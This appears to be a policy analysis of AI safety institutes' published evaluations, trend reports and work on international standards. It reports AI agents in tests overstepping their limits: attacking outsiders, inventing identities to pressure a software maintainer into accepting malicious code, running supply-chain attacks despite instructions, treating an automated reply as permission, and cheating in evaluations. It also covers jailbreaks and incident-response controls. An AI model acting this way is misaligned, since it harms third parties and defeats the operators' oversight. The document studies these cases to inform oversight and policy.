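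The developer's announcement was probably the main cause, and UK AISI may have made it easier to believe. How much UK AISI's contribution mattered depends on how sceptical the supervisor was. Suppose a supervisor acts once it is 70% confident that a company's claim is true. If the announcement raises its confidence to 60% and the independent test then raises it to 85%, the supervisor acts only because of the test. If the announcement alone raises its confidence to 80%, the supervisor would act without the test.

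Even if UK AISI deserved full credit for the ECB's demand, the demand made banks better prepared but put no pressure on Anthropic, because the banks bear the cost. The banks did need to improve. The ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). That article appeared in November, three weeks after the deadline, and plans submitted in October will not have fixed much by then.

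### Agents that attacked outsiders

UK AISI's August *Incident Report* describes an accident in the institute's own testing. Staff were comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. They had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the AI agents live internet access so the agents could download tools. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems, and it stopped every run within about an hour.

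The staff then found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

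Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

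The institute's own mistakes contributed too. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive outsiders, although OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. These mistakes can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

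The report was new and important, but its effect on developers is hard to isolate because anyone alarmed by rogue agents in August also had other reasons to be. Before the report appeared, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations.

The clearest changes were at UK AISI itself, which announced live monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access, and ran its next major network simulation disconnected from the internet. Other evaluators can copy these precautions, which reduce risk modestly because such tests give very capable agents an opportunity to do damage.

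UK AISI then used what it had learned to simulate similar behaviour, and published the results on 28 September, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). With OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. UK AISI considered the test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed the environment was simulated.

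OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the company's evidence included a simulation of 54,218 tasks, with 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 740). Both sets of results could be right, because a model may misbehave less often across a broad mix of work but be more willing to attack outsiders when it has a hard hacking task and a tempting way around it. The second tendency matters more for catastrophic risk, and it would not show up in an average over 54,218 tasks.

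OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, disclosed the finding from UK AISI's evaluation in early September, weeks before the institute published its post. On 9 September the company added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The institute's work may have prompted the warning, but OpenAI's change log doesn't link the two, and adding a warning does not in itself make the model safer.

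### A harder test and advice to British organisations

After April, UK AISI built harder simulations, because it could no longer distinguish between the best models using a network without defences. The hardest, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A US security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike the April simulation, it has strong protections and no planted route for an attacker.

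Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the test conditions, a much firmer result than the 3 out of 10 in April.

Even when an institute reports a finding carefully, press coverage can leave out the median. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives the time as "just over five hours", which must describe one of the faster runs.

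UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve their performance. But their success rate against real companies could be lower, because the simulated network had no security team to respond to the attack, the institute had turned off some of the protections in Windows, and an error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start.

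The evaluation influenced the NCSC's advice. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, discussed the evaluation in an accompanying post and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he advised them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems that they can't monitor properly. He also repeated the main caveat, that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

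This is still only advice, and Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new. The NCSC had worked on the simulation, so it hardly needed a public report to learn the result. Publication gave everyone else a concrete reason to follow familiar recommendations sooner. It is unknown whether they did, and they had other reasons for alarm. A week earlier, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had cut off millions of benefit claimants from online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

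UK AISI's findings may also have influenced Prime Minister Burnham. He had received them before he declared on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to preserve human control over AI. He promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. But he received the findings privately, so this is better evidence for the value of having experts inside government than for the value of publication.

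UK AISI published its post on 1 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for two weeks, so the post could only affect what happened after the release. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the company had launched the model with stricter safeguards. The institute's private advice could in principle have influenced that launch.

### Trend reports and tests of Chinese models

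UK AISI also publishes results that cover multiple models. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, summarised two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main numbers. Models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

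The government said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. Omitting recommendations makes it easier for an institute to publish regularly without getting into political fights, but it leaves readers to work out what to do, so the report's effect on decisions is hard to trace.

Its figures also went out of date quickly. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and two models then exceeded the faster trend. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. An organisation that planned its defences around the December estimate of eight months would have been badly behind by the following winter, so a trend report is useful for preparation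 mainly if the institute keeps revising it in public, as UK AISI did.

UK AISI coordinated the May 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. AISI describes it as a survey of AI progress, risks and disagreements in the field. It can give legislators in countries without their own institute a common account of the evidence. It doesn't identify a fault that a particular company could repair, so it can affect developers only through those legislators.

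The US centre has tested Chinese models. In July 2026 it and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. This finding may help a government judge how much time it has and discourage companies from adopting a weaker product. But it puts little pressure on the developers most likely to create catastrophic risk, which on this evidence were American.

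### What the US centre stopped publishing

An institute's freedom to publish also depends on its own government. The Associated Press story on the US centre, carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had begun asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. So the centre stopped publishing test results for particular systems, but the story doesn't report an end to its guidance on how to run tests. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, which suggests that the change happened around then.

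The reason isn't public, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The centre's acting director also runs its parent institute, so perhaps nobody had the time and authority to approve reports. But critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House told the AP that it might lead to findings being altered or muted to benefit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

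A centre with more money and direct access to the White House might test more models and have more influence over developers in private. But unless it published its findings, it would not help a hospital or a foreign government that needs to know what those models can do.

An institute that withholds some results without explaining why makes its earlier publications harder to interpret. If it published every result, readers could infer from the absence of bad news about a model that the institute had found none. When it publishes only some results, they can't tell whether a model with no published results did well, did badly or was never tested.

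UK AISI kept publishing throughout, including findings that embarrassed American companies. But it is part of a government department, and no law requires it to publish, so a British minister could presumably stop it just as easily. A law could require an institute to release its findings by a fixed date, except for dangerous details. This would constrain the institute's own government without giving the institute any power over companies.

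### Objections to publishing

Developers might control what an institute publishes. A company can make access conditional on seeing a draft, or on the institute waiting until after the launch to publish. UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show that developers aren't blocking every unflattering finding. But the British government won't say which models UK AISI tests, so outsiders can't check whether some results are missing. The institute could largely solve this by listing the models it has tested and giving a date by which it will report on each.

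Published results might also help attackers. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, and "selective disclosure" of the rest. Evaluators would withhold hacking datasets, what they have learned about defeating safeguards, and material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Withholding these protects the public and keeps test questions out of developers' training data.

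The boundary is not always so clear. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Such research helps developers, including those that have no agreement with the institute, test their safeguards. But it can also help attackers if a company hasn't fixed the weakness. Publishing only the success rate is much less risky. Criminals may learn from it which model is worth attacking, but they could often learn that by trying the models themselves.

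False reassurance is probably a bigger problem than either of these, because it has already happened. In its December 2025 report, UK AISI said that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, agents in the institute's own tests invented identities to deceive a real programmer. The statement may have been accurate when it was published, but it was a bad guide to how the next year's models would behave.

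A model's failure to complete an attack can mislead in the same way. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in an ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed all the institute's simulations.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, and that models cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. An institute can reduce the risk of false reassurance by reporting that it failed to get a particular version to do something with a given budget, instead of declaring the model safe. Readers may still conclude that the model is safe, especially if the developer repeats the result in its publicity.

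### Publishing without privileged access

Most institutes can't count on seeing unreleased models, but they can still publish useful work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it, and the developer can't withdraw access or ask for changes to the findings. With closed models, an institute can at least test the version available to ordinary customers.

The most useful finding for an institute to publish may be an estimate of how far open models are behind closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. When the gap is narrower, fixing a closed model's safeguards protects the public for less time, because an open model with similar abilities is released sooner.

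The estimate turns a finding about a closed model into a rough deadline. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, open models should match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Organisations that read the NCSC's advice in December would have one to four months to follow it. The forecast is shaky because it applies a gap measured on particular tasks to a different, harder task. But a bank or hospital can plan around a rough date more easily than around a success rate on a simulated network.

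An institute in Singapore or South Korea could produce much of this comparison itself. Closed models would be harder to assess, because the public version may refuse a hacking task that the model is able to do. The institute could use UK AISI's published scores instead, or measure how much help the public versions actually give. Measuring that help is arguably a better guide to the immediate danger from ordinary criminals, though a worse one to what a thief who stole the model could do.

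Researchers can also study safeguards on open models in ways they rarely can on closed ones. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. It found that removing the material is effective, but that people may be able to undo the effect with further training. Developers could use such a result before releasing the next open model, without anyone needing to negotiate access.

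Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, not just the underlying models. This approach suits an institute with little access to developers, because such an institute can test the systems that local hospitals, banks and ministries use, and can do so in local languages.

None of this can provide a warning before a closed model is released. It also can't reveal what happens when a developer uses a model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

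## Shaping international technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to do something, such as test a product or respond to an accident. An institute can help write one without legal powers. Its country doesn't need to host a frontier developer either, because the main international committee on AI gives every participating country one vote. Singapore's advice on testing whole AI systems currently affects only the organisations that choose to follow it. If an international committee turned the same methods into a standard, customers, insurers and courts in many countries might start to expect organisations to use them.

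Shaping standards lowers catastrophic risk only if the institute adds something useful that a standard would otherwise have lacked. The standard must also address dangerous capabilities or loss of control and come out before it is obsolete, and someone with leverage over frontier developers must demand that they follow it. Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore have gained some influence over AI standards, but mostly through ministries and national standards bodies, and mostly over standards that have little to do with catastrophe. The most relevant new text of 2026 came from three US agencies, which wrote it in months, outside the formal committees.

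### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Technical standards are voluntary by default, but Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that they can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The EU AI Act does this. Under Article 40, a company that follows a European standard written for the Act and listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

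Some American states have weaker versions. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially comply with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI. California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A developer could describe very little without penalty, but making materially false statements about what it does would break the law.

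Private parties can make a standard binding too. A customer can write it into a contract, and an insurer can ask about it before setting a premium. If somebody sues a developer for negligence, the court can use a published standard to help judge whether the company took reasonable care, though the standard isn't conclusive. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the US agencies' new guidance on AI incidents to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. The lawyer is a member of NIST's own AI consortium, and the forecast isn't evidence that any insurer or court has used the guidance.

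International standards also have an advantage over national ones in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows an international standard for a legitimate purpose is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A small trading country like Singapore could therefore require a test with less fear of a complaint if the test came from an international standard. But the agreement covers only goods, and a model that people use over the internet may count as a service.

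Insurers and courts can push developers to follow a standard when doing so is cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following an incident-handling standard costs a developer $2 million a year. Its insurer takes $500,000 off the premium, and its annual chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit falls from 4% to 2%, which is worth another $2 million. The total benefit of $2.5 million exceeds the cost, so the developer should follow the standard. If the standard instead required a delay that cost $200 million, these incentives would be far too small. A standard without a regulator behind it is therefore more likely to improve logging and emergency procedures than to stop a dangerous release.

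### Who writes AI standards

Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It held its first meeting in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). By August 2024 it had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more. It had 39 voting members and 26 observers.

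Each country sends one organisation, usually its national standards body, so AI safety institutes have no vote. The US centre sits inside a standards agency, but it has no vote either, because the American National Standards Institute represents the United States. An institute can advise its national body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group.

A full international standard normally goes through five stages:

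- Proposal: members vote on whether to start the project, usually over twelve weeks. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast and at least five members that promise to send experts.
- Drafting: an editor prepares the text with a working group of experts. A convenor chairs the group.
- Committee review: the national bodies comment, and the experts revise the draft until there is broad agreement.
- Enquiry: national bodies vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
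- Publication, in some cases after a final vote on the revised text.

The committee then reviews the standard every five years, or sooner if it chooses. Convenors and editors can't impose their views, but they run the discussions and propose the wording, so holding these posts is a reasonable sign of influence.

The European committee, JTC 21, writes the standards for the EU AI Act, and the EU AI Office oversees the work. JTC 21 belongs to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Their members are European national bodies, with larger countries' votes counting for more, so Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India have no vote. But ISO and CEN can develop and adopt standards together under the Vienna Agreement, and SC 42 has had a group that works with JTC 21 to do this. An editor in Tokyo can therefore write text that ends up with legal force in Europe. JTC 21 doesn't have to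 accept such text, though, and it chose to write its own quality management standard for the AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

NIST can publish guidance without a vote. Companies and foreign governments use its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework much as they would a formal international standard, though it isn't one. NIST's documents are also free, while most ISO and IEC standards must be bought.

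### Three models of cooperation

Fort proposes three ways in which institutes could take part, and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise.

One option is for the institutes of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, along with similar bodies such as the EU AI Office, to write standards themselves. Fort expects this group to be fast and expert but to have limited legitimacy, because most of its members are rich US allies and China in particular might reject the results. This approach would suit subjects on which like-minded countries can agree, such as safety thresholds for frontier models. The institutes in the Network already test models together and publish advice on good practice, but they haven't issued common thresholds.

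Another model would bring the United States and China together, perhaps with the Seoul signatories, to agree on a safety baseline. Fort rates this model medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise, and suggests incident response plans as a good subject. There is no public sign that institutes have tried this. US agencies wrote guidance on AI incidents in 2026 without China.

Institutes could also work through SC 42 by advising their national standards bodies. Fort considers this route legitimate but slow, and weak on expertise because those bodies are generalists. It is the easiest route to set up, since the committee already exists, and it has been used the most. Fort thinks SC 42 would be best at agreeing on terminology and on how systems connect, and assigns testing standards to the smaller group of allies. Singapore has nevertheless taken a testing standard directly to SC 42.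 A country that wants others to use its methods has good reason to prefer SC 42, because its vote there counts as much as America's.

### How much influence smaller states have

Outsiders can check several signs of influence in the committee's records. The table counts these signs using ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from an October meeting in France, and the parent committee's list of officers from November 2024.

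| Country | Groups convened going into 2025 | Editor posts renewed (of 27) | Editors nominated for proposed new projects (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *For comparison:* Ireland | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| United States | 1, and the committee chair | 2 | 0 |

Japan held as many of these editor posts as Britain and twice as many as the United States. All six proposed projects had nominees from Asia. The United States objected to four of them, including all three with Indian editors, and Britain also objected to four. The committee sent every one of them to a ballot anyway. The countries with the most advanced AI companies evidently can't stop SC 42 from considering a project. But those companies can ignore a standard they think is bad, so outvoting their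 governments may not achieve much.

The institutes had little to do with this influence. South Korea launched its institute a month after the meeting, and India set one up after that. Japan's institute had existed since February, but a Japanese convenor had led one of the working groups since the group began. Ireland, which had no AI safety institute, was about to convene two of the five main working groups. Influence apparently depends on a national standards body sending experienced people to meetings for years.

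The six proposals also had little to do with catastrophic risk. They covered describing machine learning models, removing personal details from data, the reliability of AI systems, a template for documenting ethical implications, cooperation between humans and machines, and the quality of generative AI's output.

#### Singapore

Singapore has worked on AI standards mainly through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and Enterprise Singapore, a business agency that also handles standards. In 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check an AI system against principles such as safety, fairness and transparency.

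IMDA and NIST then mapped AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Such a mapping pairs each item in one framework with the closest item in the other, so a company that has completed one knows how much of the other remains. IMDA later did the same for ISO/IEC 42001. The mappings reduce paperwork for companies that operate in several countries, but they are weak evidence of influence because they don't change the American or international text. The NIST mapping also dates from October 2023, seven months before Singapore designated its institute.

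Singapore took on a more ambitious project in April 2026, when it hosted SC 42's meeting and promoted its own proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The proposal covers benchmarking (running a fixed set of tests) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare. This could also help with testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model's score can depend heavily on how testers run it.

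However, the project covers only systems that take text and produce text, and the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 did much more than that. ISO lists the project as a technical specification, which is easier to approve than a full standard, and places it at the start of the drafting stage, with a working draft.

The agencies' announcement mentions Singapore's AI Safety Institute only once, as part of the country's general commitment to trustworthy AI. The institute may have advised on the proposal without credit, but IMDA and Enterprise Singapore took public responsibility for it.

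*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, consulted the institute on this newer toolkit, along with government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The toolkit helps companies check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. It is national guidance, not a standard, but Singapore could propose it to SC 42. The foundation has also accredited its first five commercial testing firms, which could apply such a standard once it exists.

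#### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan influences SC 42 through its national standards body. A Japanese editor led early work on guidelines for auditing companies against ISO/IEC 42001, under a decision SC 42 made in Seoul in April 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Leading this work could affect how strictly auditors worldwide apply the standard.

Japan's institute has produced guidance under its own name. In 2024 it worked with NIST on a mapping between Japan's AI guidelines for business and the American framework. Japan AISI has also written a framework for responding to AI incidents, based on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. It argues that such guides don't deal adequately with systems whose reasoning nobody can observe and whose behaviour nobody can control, so it adds observability and controllability as criteria. So far there is no sign that NIST has borrowed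 from the Japanese institute in return. NIST is now revising SP 800-61, and the new edition will be a fair test of whether the Japanese additions were influential.

South Korea's institute belongs to ETRI, a state research organisation that says it leads the drafting of ISO/IEC 42119-7, a standard on red teaming. Singapore's proposal builds on that document, so Korean text may influence how companies test AI even in countries that never deal with the Korean institute. But ETRI worked on international standards long before it had an AI safety institute, and it is unclear how much of the draft the institute's own staff have written. A Korean also convenes the parent committee's advisory group on emerging technology, which could help the country add new subjects to the agenda.

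India relies heavily on private companies for its SC 42 experts. Many of those that its national standards body, BIS, lists work for Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys or Intel India, although some are independent or belong to BIS itself. The Indian institute has no visible role in the three proposals of October 2024, which predate it.

### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST's AI centre (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, and the guidance applies to existing systems.

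It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight. The guidance therefore deals with loss of control, even though NIST leaves it off the centre's list of example risks. The practices fall into five stages:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2): build technical controls and get staff ready. Agents should have the fewest permissions they need and reach only approved parts of the network. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.
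- Detect (3 and 4): watch for unexpected activity, and test whether the monitoring works. Agents must not be able to interfere with the monitors or the logs.
- Respond (5 and 6): preserve evidence and shut down the activity. The developer should pause similar agents too, and have humans and models from another family check the facts.
- Recover (7): verify containment before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery shouldn't teach the model to hide such behaviour.
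- Report (8, 9 and 10): warn the affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

In UK AISI's July accident, a strict list of approved sites would have blocked some of the agents' attacks on outsiders, but not an attack that went through an approved site.

The agencies worked quickly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to work with industry to include AI in response standards, as Raunak and Cihon explained at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The practices appeared five months after that workshop and three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By comparison, NIST published SP 800-61 in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

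The agencies didn't need an international ballot. ExecutiveGov reports that they took comments from a task group in NIST's consortium, and that the centre drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely. This is the clearest case of an institute using such experience to write guidance relevant to catastrophic risk. The practices may also be added to more established documents, which change more slowly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to adapt SP 800-61 to AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

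Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January, before the American practices appeared. The National Law Review article overlooks this when it calls the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about mitigating the risks of agents. The American practices are more specialised, since they deal with training and evaluation at the companies that build the most capable agents.

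An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, though his own tally suggests there were probably more than 80. About half of these incidents affected an outside party, and he argues that the guidance does little for those outsiders. His company sells security services, which gives him a commercial interest, but the problem is real. He writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The eighth practice is for developers to warn affected parties, but it doesn't cover how a hospital could detect somebody else's agent in its network. He also objects to the definition of a control incident, which excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden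 instructions.

Developers face no penalty for ignoring the practices, and it is too early to tell whether they follow them. The NSA "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices and singles out those protecting military systems and the defence industry, where the government has leverage as a buyer. Legal reporting duties still apply, but developers can choose whether to tell CAISSI and the NSA about other incidents and near misses. If they report these, the US centre will get information it has no authority to demand.

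Other countries wouldn't automatically see those reports. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that countries and companies can learn from each other's serious failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). A shared definition of an incident would make such a scheme much easier to run, and the American one is an obvious candidate.

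### Whether standards can keep up

Formal standards take years, while developers release leading models within weeks of each other. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a project on verifying and validating AI systems. By October 2024, it had moved publication to July 2026, more than four years after that decision. A taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities went to a ballot in 2023 and has a target date of April 2027, after an extension that Britain opposed. The committee also extended several other projects to 36 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 200-fold in 36 months, but only double in the five months between the NIST workshop and the October practices.

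SC 42 knows about the problem. Ng Cher Pong, the head of IMDA, listed keeping pace with AI among three priorities when he opened the April 2026 meeting, according to Ler (2026), in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*. ISO has several faster types of document:

- A technical specification, like the one Singapore is working on, can skip the enquiry stage.
- A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the committee members that vote.
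- An international workshop agreement comes from an open workshop instead of a committee and can be ready within a year.

Guidance has less authority than formal standards because fewer countries have agreed to it, but institutes can revise it every few months. They would do better to keep capability thresholds in guidance, since a threshold based on last year's models soon becomes outdated, and to put procedures into formal standards. An instruction to replay an incident before restarting an agent, for example, will probably still make sense for models that don't exist yet.

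Companies also supply much of the expertise. They understand their systems best, but they can steer a standard towards what they already do. The US centre faces this problem too. The consortium members who commented on the October practices were on a task group for organisations that build and test highly capable agents. One presentation at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), covered information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association. Fort argues that institutes could counter this influence by becoming the main advisers to national standards bodies, since they have technical staff and represent the public. But most institutes would need a broader mandate and more people for this, and committee work would take engineers away from testing models.

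The most serious problem is that published AI standards mainly cover terminology and management. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, and regularly check its own work, but the standard doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, which shows that a frontier developer may adopt a voluntary standard. Eighteen months later, the company disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Good management may have helped the company find and disclose these incidents, but it didn't prevent them.

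Some guidance addresses dangerous capabilities. For example, a NIST draft on managing misuse has separate appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. But a committee can't standardise a method that researchers haven't worked out. In 2025 the US centre held three workshops on how to monitor AI systems after release, and the resulting report by NIST (2026) is largely a list of gaps, barriers and open questions. Institutes are probably more useful for filling such gaps than for attending committee meetings, because the research needs people who test advanced models, and standards bodies have few of them.

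Even a good standard needs somebody to demand it, which Singapore's government seems to recognise. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September 2026 that it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. He proposed a convention to create such institutions, which goes well beyond what an institute or technical committee could do alone.

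The EU quickly produced a code of practice for general-purpose AI that addresses catastrophic risk and is backed by a regulator. Work began in September 2024, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

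Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can use the code to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, while other developers have to do so in some other way. The code therefore addresses the complaint that standards are too slow and too general, but the body behind it, the EU AI Office, has legal powers that most institutes lack.

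An institute in Seoul or Singapore has no vote on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or on European standards, but it can still influence both. The code calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluations, and an institute can help work out what those are. A developer can cite an institute's published method to the EU's AI Office, and the office can ask a developer why it used a weaker one.

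## Setting the agenda of the international network

An institute in Seoul or Singapore also meets the EU AI Office as a fellow member of the Network, which institutes from nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. Membership gives a small institute no authority over the others, but it can bring agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which questions a group studies and in what terms, though not the outcome. For example, Singapore would use this power if it persuaded its partners to test whether safeguards work in Malay, whatever the tests found.

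For agenda-setting to reduce catastrophic risk, a small institute has to contribute work that others find useful, and they have to take up the problem it chose. A partner with leverage over frontier developers then has to act on the problem in a way it otherwise would not have. Only two partners have much leverage. The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The US centre has no such powers, but most frontier developers are American, and the US government showed with its export restrictions in June 2026 that it can change a model's release.

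Singapore has influenced what the Network studies. It led or co-led every joint test the Network has published, and the members' shared advice reflects its interest in languages other than English. There is little sign that a regulator or developer has acted differently as a result, and most of the subjects studied had little to do with catastrophic risk.

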